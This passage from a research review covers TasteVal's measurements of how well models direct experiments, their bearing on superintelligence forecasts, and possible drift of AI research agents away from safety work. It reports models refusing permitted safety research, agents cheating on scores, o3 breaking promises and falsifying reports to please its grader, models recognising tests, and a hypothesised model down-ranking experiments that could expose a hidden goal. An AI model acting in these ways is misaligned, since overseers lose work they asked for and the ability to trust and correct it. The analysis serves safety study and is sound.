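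Sometimes later evidence shows which experiment was the better choice, even though nobody ran the rejected one. In Sun and colleagues' coding example, a test of a larger model would have used the same faulty scorer, so its results would have been meaningless too. Such cases can be graded reliably, but they mostly test whether a model can spot an error, not whether it can choose the more informative of two sound experiments.

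ResearchTrails could support a better test than the one Gong and colleagues ran. It includes about 1,600 decisions in which researchers replaced one choice with another that served the same purpose. A model could see both choices and predict which one the researchers kept. But researchers often don't explain a change in the commit, and they may replace a method because it is slow or because a reviewer asked them to.

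At a detour fork, the agent tried one direction, saw it fail, and then tried a better one, so there are results for both. But what it learned from the failure may have helped the second attempt succeed. Pan and colleagues reject cases where only hindsight could have suggested the better direction, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Parallel forks avoid this, but each direction usually has only one run, and luck can decide which succeeds. If the better direction succeeds with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, then among pairs where exactly one succeeds, the answer key is right with probability

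$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.4$, this is 78%, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in about a fifth of cases. Pan and colleagues try to remove misleading cases like these by keeping only forks where the decision seems to explain the outcome. In a check of 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed, two people agreed with the answer key in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference. But they had already seen how each direction turned out, so they couldn't tell whether a repeat would give the same result.

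Repeating the runs would help more. With ten runs in each direction, the better direction would come out ahead about 94% of the time, excluding ties. This is practical for agents, because someone can copy all the files at the fork and restart from there. It could also work for human projects with complete code histories. A test designer could restore the code from the day of the decision and have an agent carry out both the researchers' choice and the model's.

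That is practical when an experiment takes a few hours on one chip, but not when it takes a month. For longer projects, shadow evaluations come closest, because the researchers and the agent each follow their own approach to the end. But experts may need days to review one paper, and the people best able to compare the two approaches may be biased toward the one they already chose.

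## How well do models choose when they direct a whole series of experiments?

Replaying a past project doesn't reveal where a rejected choice would have led. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by giving models and human experts the same unsolved task and the same computing time, and letting each direct a whole series of experiments. Every task has a score, so they can compare any two series, even if the choices in them were very different.

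### A Researcher that writes no code

Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher, and the agent that codes and runs its experiments the Coder. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. The Researcher can search the web, look at the training data and follow a run's learning curve, but it can't run experiments itself or see the Coder's code.

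To keep the two roles apart, Jaffe and Sherburn added two monitors, which are also language models. One rejects an experiment description if it contains code or leaves research decisions to the Coder. The other rejects a report if the Coder has interpreted the results or suggested what to try next. Another model answers the Researcher's questions about the Coder's progress. Every expert used it, asking a median of 28 questions, but models in the Researcher role asked nothing in 31% of their runs.

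The split might handicap a model that judges experiments better when it has written the code itself. Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both jobs, although the margin of error is wide. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to pursue score increases that were due to chance.

The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for another task that they didn't use. The Researcher must pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error, with each language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share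 would mean repeating every Zulu page more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether that much repetition is worth it, how strictly to filter out junk, and what order to put the pages in, and testing any of these uses up computing time.

Each run can last up to 120 hours and use a single H100 chip for up to 40 of them. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the chip is idle counts only towards the 120 hours. Experiments run one at a time. The Researcher sees each submission's score on a validation set, which is data for checking progress, and then names one submission as final. The run's result is that submission's score on a hidden test set.

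The 24 experts had done research related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, so an average model run is compared with the best of about three people's attempts. But the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so a researcher with the usual AI tools might well do better than the baseline.

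### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

The compute multiplier is how many times less computing time a model needs than the expert baseline to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at $s$, the final score of whichever run did worse:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's hours to reach } s}{\text{model's hours to reach } s}$$

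To calculate the multiplier, they count the worse run as taking its whole budget to reach its final score. Suppose the budget is 40 hours and the expert finishes with a score of 1. If a model reaches 1 after 20 hours before going on to 1.5, the multiplier is $40/20 = 2$. If a weaker model finishes at 0.8, which the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is $10/40 = 0.25$. They use geometric averages, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 average to 1.

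The performance multiplier compares final scores and ignores how long they took:

$$\text{performance multiplier} = \frac{\text{model's final score} - \text{naive score}}{\text{expert's final score} - \text{naive score}}$$

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak submission that requires no taste. If the score is an error rate and the naive submission scores 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the model 3.8, the performance multiplier is $(3.8 - 5.0)/(4.0 - 5.0) = 1.2$, whether the model took 10 hours or 40.

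The compute multiplier doesn't work well for models far from the expert's level. Suppose the expert's first submission, after two hours, scores 0.4. A model that finishes at 0.3 and one that finishes at 0.1 both get $2/40 = 0.05$, because the expert's first submission beat both. For a model far above the expert, the multiplier depends only on how soon the model passed the expert's best score, so later improvement adds nothing.

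Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5) and compare each model with the reference closest to it in time. They date the experts to the release of Opus 4.8. Models close enough to two references to be compared with both connect the scales. If such a model is twice as efficient as GPT-4 and a tenth as efficient as the experts, the experts are 20 times as efficient as GPT-4. A weak model that is 1.5 times as efficient as GPT-4 then gets $1.5/20 = 0.075$ on the expert scale.

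This method assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. Even the main result for Opus 5.5 depends on that assumption, because its multiplier comes from a comparison with Opus 5. But the recent trend in the multiplier changes little when every model is compared directly with the experts.

### How the models did

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models, with six runs per model on each task. These are some of the results:

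| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
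| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 (0.58–1.26) | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose compute multiplier is clearly above the experts'. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its result barely changes (2.25) when everyone is compared on only the other seven. The intervals are wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another.

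The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from which experts happened to be recruited, because Jaffe and Sherburn treat the baseline as fixed. If they had recruited six people per task instead of about three, the best attempt would have been about 0.4 standard deviations of expert skill better. We don't know how much computing time that represents. If one standard deviation meant a factor of two in efficiency, the stronger baseline would lower Opus 5.5's multiplier from 2.3 to about 1.7.

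The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The faster trend covers less than a year and the exact date of the change is uncertain, but the faster growth remains when Jaffe and Sherburn drop the two newest models or change how they link the references. They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, because the choice of tasks tends to raise or lower all the multipliers together.

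The performance multiplier shows no significant acceleration. It has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8).

### Why final scores haven't accelerated too

Both trends can hold because later improvements in a run take more compute than earlier ones. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.8 after 5 hours and 0.9 after 10, but needs all 40 hours to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.8 has a compute multiplier of $5/40 = 0.125$, one that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1. From the first model to the third, the final score rises by a quarter while the compute multiplier rises eightfold.

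Once models have passed the expert, their compute multipliers can keep rising with no change in their final scores. A model that passes the expert's best score after 10 hours has twice the compute multiplier of one that takes 20, even if both finish with a score of 1.1. The results follow this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the compute multiplier rose about fourfold and the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold. From GPT-5 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 19-fold, but the performance multiplier rose only 2.2-fold.

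Counting the worse run's whole budget as the time it took may also exaggerate recent growth. Suppose the expert reaches a final score after 10 hours and then makes no more progress. A model that finishes just below that score gets $10/40 = 0.25$. A slightly better model that reaches the score after 20 hours and finishes just above it gets $40/20 = 2$, even though the expert reached that score first. Recent models have overtaken the best expert on average, so jumps like this could account for part of the growth since December.

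Final scores may also have accelerated slightly. Jaffe and Sherburn again found 11 December 2025 to be the most likely date for a change in the trend, but a change that clear would appear by chance about one time in eight. Either way, the practical gain in final quality is much smaller than the headline multiplier suggests. With the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5 improves on the naive submission by only 14% more than the best expert does.

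### What the experts still do better

Models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds. Skipping repeats saves computing time, but if a model tries 20 useless changes once each, the best of them will typically beat the average by almost 1.9 standard deviations of the noise, and the model may spend the rest of its budget building on that change.

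TasteVal probably understates how harmful this fault is, because its tasks have less noise than many real projects. On the four tasks in the prediction study, chance variation was about a fifth as large as the usual change between experiments.

The experts also worked in smaller steps. Their best attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments, about twice as many as the top models proposed. The experts typically changed one thing at a time and cancelled 11% of their experiments. Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. It cancelled fewer than 3% of its experiments, usually because of bugs, so it rarely dropped an idea partway through.

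Some of these weaknesses may be habits that a different set-up could change. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version in which Opus 5 had to write at least 200,000 tokens, including its reasoning, before it could sit idle during an experiment. The model then often made numerical predictions of its results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely. It also cancelled about 15% of its experiments. On six tasks, this version cost 53% more than the usual one and was 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval for efficiency (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

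Older models had more basic problems. OpenAI's o1, for example, typically made one valid submission and then only adjusted that submission's settings. Newer models are better at using the whole budget. 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement after the first 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### No invented methods

To see whether models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and give each of 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, one of four labels. "Tuned" submissions follow a known recipe with adjusted settings, and "composed" ones combine published components without changing them much. "Modified" submissions change the structure of at least one component, and "invented" ones have a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

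None of the 540 submissions counted as invented. Fable 5 also labelled about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions either. Most submissions counted as tuned in runs with less than half of the experts' efficiency, and as composed in more efficient runs. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one of its 30 submissions count as modified.

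But the experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't show a difference between models and people, and may have more to do with the tasks. With 40 hours on one chip, combining methods that are known to work is probably a better choice than developing a new one. Invention might be more useful in a longer project, but TasteVal gives no evidence about how models would do in one.

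### What each run costs

An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, counting all the agents and the chip, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly salary. Jaffe and Sherburn think models could do much better if their runs had the same budget as the experts' runs. A model could make several attempts and keep the best, for example, or think for longer between experiments.

The 40 hours on the chip account for only about $100 of either total, so at this scale replacing the expert saves far more money than choosing better experiments does. But if a run used 1,000 chips instead of one and everything else stayed the same, the chips would cost about $100,000 and the expert's run would be only 9% more expensive than the model's. A compute multiplier of 2.3 could then save more than half of the chip costs, which is much more than replacing the expert would save.

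### Is this taste or just optimisation?

One can object that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a score, which is not what most people mean by taste. TasteVal supplies the problem and the score, so the Researcher never has to judge whether the problem is worth solving or whether the score measures the right thing. Human researchers with good taste are often valued for those judgments, such as finding a promising question or realising that everyone is measuring the wrong quantity. The Researcher also gets quick feedback, since scoring typically takes less than ten minutes.

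Jaffe and Sherburn don't claim to measure the choice of problem, and they acknowledge that progress on their tasks has come from tuning and from moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. Their tasks also don't require coordination with other agents, unlike most work at a frontier lab.

Optimising a score with a limited budget requires judgment about experiments. A model that makes about 25 proposals in 40 hours can't try everything, so it faces the same kind of decision as the agent with fifteen candidate experiments. Adjusting settings alone doesn't get a model far, since o1 mostly did this and had a compute multiplier of only 0.07. Cheating doesn't explain the top models' results either, since an auditing agent found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting.

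Jaffe and Sherburn also directly tested what happens without a visible score on four of the tasks. They withheld the scoring rule, the validation data and the validation scores, and told the Researcher only that its submissions would get a hidden score.

| Model | Multiplier with scoring rule | Multiplier without it | Share remaining (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
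| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

The multiplier roughly halved for both models, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of four fifths. The experts had the scoring rule when they set the baseline and might also have done worse without it, so the lower figures may underestimate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions.

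Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often tested on public datasets it had chosen as likely matches for the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for an unknown measure is closer to what people usually mean by taste, and Opus 5, the newer model, seems to have done it better.

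A model that experiments efficiently may not be good at judging proposals. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than the expert baseline on TasteVal, but its performance was close to chance in the main results of Baig and colleagues. Their test is too small to prove that these are separate abilities, but we can't assume that a model with a high TasteVal score will also be good at choosing research problems.

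### What the result would do to forecasts

Forecasters of AI progress have usually had to guess how quickly AI's research taste will improve, and their forecasts can depend heavily on that guess. If better AI systems choose better experiments, the same chips produce more progress, which leads to still better systems. The AI Futures Model, a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last.

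The model expresses improvement in taste relative to general capability, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared their multipliers with each AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. They put this figure into the version of the model that uses the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026, which assume about 8 points per doubling:

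| Forecast | Kokotajlo's estimate | With the TasteVal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The 95% interval for the TasteVal rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo assumed. So TasteVal doesn't show that the assumption was wrong, and the true change to the forecast could be anywhere from zero to more than the table shows.

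The starting point also matters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's forecast for when AI will be so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Using the TasteVal rate with Lifland's other assumptions would presumably give later dates for superintelligence than those in the table.

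These forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat the uncertainty. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In the median case, AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 does better than the best of about three experts, but only on well-defined problems.

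Task length is another reason to be careful. METR (2025) asked experts and experienced forecasters what evidence would change their minds about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Both groups thought the acceleration more likely if AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the forecasters. They thought beating people on day-long tasks would be weak evidence. The median expert in TasteVal worked for 67 hours, which is between a day and a month.

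Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could sustain its own progress. For that to happen, each point on the capabilities index has to increase research effort by at least 0.154 on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 0.09, not counting taste. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points adds up to $\ln 2/4.6 = 0.151$ per point, so each point yields about 16% more progress from the same computing time.

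How much this matters depends on the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. In a fully automated lab, progress would sustain itself for most of the returns to better researchers that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending, it would not sustain itself at all.

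Both calculations assume that the compute multiplier grows as fast in frontier research as it does on TasteVal, relative to general capability. The multipliers themselves can differ, since the doubling time would stay the same if messier problems always cut them in half. Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 had similar drops without the scoring rule, which is compatible with this, but that comparison covers only two models on four single-chip tasks. Frontier labs run many large experiments at once, and extra chips don't give a researcher more rounds in which to learn from earlier results. Jaffe and Sherburn think that the multiplier for parallel work may be growing even faster. Their forecast for the AI Futures Model also assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, are improving at the same rate. If those parts are improving more slowly, superintelligence would arrive later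 than they forecast.

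## What could make an AI's choices drift toward capabilities work or away from oversight?

A model can direct experiments well on an assigned problem and still favour the wrong kinds of problem when it chooses for itself. Selection drift is a gradual change in the kinds of experiment an AI favours that the experiments' merit doesn't explain. Suppose the agent from the opening example works for a company that wants both faster learning and better ways to detect deception, and its candidate experiments are split evenly between the two aims. Its shortlists might come to consist mostly of learning experiments because those are better, but it is drift if equally good deception-detection experiments rank lower than they used to.

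A small bias against safety experiments can have a large effect on which experiments get run. Suppose a long list contains equal numbers of safety and capabilities experiments, and the merit of both kinds follows the same bell curve, but the agent rates every safety experiment half a standard deviation too low. If the company runs the top fifth of the list, safety experiments get about a third of the places instead of half. If it runs only the top fiftieth, they get less than a quarter. The same bias therefore reduces the safety share further as agents propose more experiments for the same computing time.

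Nobody seems to have shown this drift in a working research agent. There is evidence about some of its possible causes, but much of the argument that it could happen is still conjecture.

### Results that are easy to measure

Much of the training companies give their models rewards results that a program can check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities research is easier to check this way than safety research. But nobody has shown that a model trained on checkable tasks then ranks checkable experiments higher.

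There is a plausible way for it to happen. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how reinforcement learning changes habits that nobody meant to reward. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in one output, $T$ the average amount over all outputs, and $\omega$ the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. For a trait that is visible in the output itself,

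$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The Price equation from evolutionary biology can describe how training shifts the mix of experiments an agent proposes. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are easy to measure, and a training step makes each of these 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance between being easy to measure and the relative change in likelihood is 0.05, so the share of easy-to-measure proposals rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the training rewards only good results.

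The equation is true of any training step, so it can't predict which traits will spread. Soubki and colleagues also ran an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following suggestions was presumably a good way for a model this weak at arithmetic to earn reward, and the habit persisted when the suggestions were wrong. A preference for experiments with clean results could spread in the same way, but a very small model answering arithmetic questions is very different from a model that plans research.

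### When a safety problem has a score

If the difficulty is measurement, agents should do well on safety problems that have a score, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents tried to fix these failures in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

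For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated, for each one,

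$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

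Scores rose for all ten failures. The leading method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the failure in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a simulated audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

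Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, measurement noise would put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations of that noise above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

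They also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This is better evidence that agents don't need an expert to suggest a method when the problem is already well defined.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

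The disadvantage seems to come from lacking a good score, not from being safety research. But people had picked the failures and the benchmarks, so the agents never had to choose between safety and capabilities work. Chen and colleagues expect agents to have more trouble with failures that are new or rare, or that appear only during days of work, and warn that safety could then improve more slowly than capabilities. Success on scored failures could also cause a drift within safety research, if a company gives a growing share of its safety budget to problems that already have benchmarks. The least understood dangers could then get less attention even if the number of safety experiments stayed the same.

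### Would a test of safety judgment speed up capabilities research?

One remedy is to create answer keys for questions that have no score, as Baig and colleagues did with TASTE. A reader discussing the benchmark objected that this was almost the same as creating a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could then use to improve its models. If the reader is right, a test built to help safety research could also speed up capabilities research.

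One of TASTE's creators replied that taste differs between safety and capabilities, and between questions that are easy to verify and ones that are hard to verify. Companies will build benchmarks for the easily verified questions anyway, because such benchmarks are cheaper and don't need human judges. On this view, TASTE mainly reduces uncertainty about how well models judge the questions that are hard to verify. The creator also doubted that training toward one hard benchmark would improve judgment in general, since models would probably be much stronger already if such gains transferred easily.

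The creator conceded in the reply that capabilities research also has hard-to-verify questions, and that a large collection of benchmarks built on such questions would help companies find training methods that carry over from one benchmark to another. TASTE's procedure for getting cleaner labels from experts could also be useful outside safety, but the creator expected safety researchers to use it much more than capabilities researchers, who might work it out for themselves anyway.

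With only 92 pairs, the benchmark probably can't do much to advance either safety or capabilities research. In the longer run, the benefit and the risk are hard to separate, because training on such tests is useful only if it improves a model's judgment of safety proposals unlike the ones it has seen. The more widely that improvement carries over, the more likely it is to reach capabilities proposals as well. The argument that such training would already have made models stronger is weak if few companies have tried it.

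### Answer keys that preserve old priorities

An answer key built from citations or published benchmark gains rewards what researchers in a field already value. A model trained on citations, like Tong and colleagues', might therefore learn to undervalue safety proposals if they attract fewer citations than equally good capabilities work. Pairing papers within a subfield wouldn't prevent this, because a subfield can contain both kinds of paper. Tong and colleagues didn't compare safety and capabilities papers, so this bias is a conjecture.

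There is stronger evidence that agents' ideas stay close to existing work. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas from five agent designs and five language models, across 155 research areas in 12 fields. Each agent started from five related papers, and most designs could search for more. Tang and Yang measured how similar the ideas were in meaning and compared them with human papers from the same areas.

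The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. They were also about a fifth closer to the five starting papers than later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was not in the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. In computer science and the other technical fields, the agents almost always kept an existing question.

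These figures probably overstate the difference. A paper may cite another for a minor reason, so some of the later human papers may have little to do with the starting topic. Language models also write in similar styles, which can make different ideas look alike to the software that compares them. And a method counts as new if it is absent from just five papers, which is an easy test to pass. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, covered an even narrower range of ideas. It was also the only model whose ideas resembled human papers cited about as often as the later human work.

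Telling agents to explore may not be enough. Tang and Yang asked for novel ideas in all of their agent designs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged sooner that they had explored enough.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also followed the literature closely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. On two other failures, the agents switched when a different method scored better, so a clear score can overcome their habit of following the literature.

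An agent that stays close to the literature keeps whatever mix of questions it starts with, so this habit doesn't by itself favour capabilities research. But an agent that reads mostly capabilities papers will probably propose mostly capabilities experiments, and a danger that nobody has written about yet may get no experiments at all.

### Pleasing the grader

Training can also teach a model to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader and the developers agree. Stating a conflict between them in the model's instructions doesn't work well, because some models recognise it as a test.

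Højmark and colleagues tested whose preferences a model follows by changing what it believed those preferences were. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one option while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows which party the model follows. The documents described only the parties' preferences, not how models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. When tested on models trained to please a known party, the method usually identified that party, but it did less well with a model trained to please users.

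The main test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool it needs to finish a coding job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
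|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify reports. The late version also followed the grader more on harmless matters of coding style, while conflicts between the other parties changed its behaviour much less. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run of an older model and mostly from short coding tasks.

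Nobody has tested how reward-seeking affects a model graded on its choice of experiments. Suppose a company tells an agent to give safety and capabilities equal weight but scores its shortlists by the benchmark gains that follow. A reward-seeking agent would probably put capabilities experiments first despite the instruction. If it believed that a reviewer was counting safety experiments, it would probably include more of them, perhaps choosing ones that look impressive but teach little. Hiding the score might not help, since models in TasteVal made up their own substitutes for the scoring rule when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it. The agent's choices would depend on who it thought was grading it, so a balanced shortlist in a test would be weak evidence about its shortlists in ordinary work.

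### Experiments that might expose the model

The most worrying possible cause, and the most speculative, is that a model has a goal its developers would remove if they knew about it. One of the candidate experiments might reveal that goal, for example by testing whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. The model would then have a reason to rank that experiment low. It could do this without falsifying any data by saying the experiment is unlikely to give a clear result, which is an ordinary reason for rejecting an experiment and is often true. This remains a hypothesis, and it requires a model that has such a goal, recognises which experiments could expose it, and keeps its motive out of any reasoning that the company reads.

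The closest evidence is about how models carry out safety research, not how they choose it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models from 2025 in simulated jobs as research assistants at a frontier AI company. Some tasks involved creating training data to change a model's behaviour, such as its tendency to preserve itself. In some cases, that model was the assistant itself. In each task, the assistant had ways to do the work badly on purpose.

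Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. A language model flagged some transcripts, but the people who reviewed a sample of them judged every one a false alarm. This is some evidence against the hypothesis for those models, but it isn't strong, because a model might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 27% to 36% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 13% to 17%.

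However, those two Claude models often openly refused safety research because of its purpose. For example, they objected to research that would make models less autonomous and to work that contributed directly to their own training. They also refused some ordinary research tasks, partly because the model running the simulation had given those tasks a more troubling purpose. A company can see a refusal and respond to it, but it might never notice if the same reluctance led a model to rank an experiment lower. This could happen even if the model had no hidden goal. Souly and colleagues didn't test rankings, so this too is a conjecture.

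### Errors that nobody detects

Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research by agents could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if no model sabotages anything. They imagine a company that uses its current agents, together with human researchers, to estimate how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing aims of its own. Making this estimate requires interpreting many indirect tests and combining their results, and they say that people make systematic mistakes in both tasks.

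Combining results is risky because even careful studies can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose the chance that the next model is dangerous starts at 50%, and ten studies each halve the odds of danger. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing. The chance of danger is then about 5%, which is about fifty times higher.

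Bowkis and colleagues next argue that agents' errors will be harder to catch than people's. Their most convincing reason is that training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. The others are less decisive:

- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. An agent might, for example, give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. But a simple search could find many such mistakes once somebody knows to look.
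- Agents that share their training are likely to make the same errors. A company could reduce this problem by using models from several developers, and human researchers share assumptions too.
- Agents produce more research than people can read. Other agents could help to check it, although they might share the same blind spots.
- Future solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow. This would be a serious problem, but it is a prediction about much more capable models.

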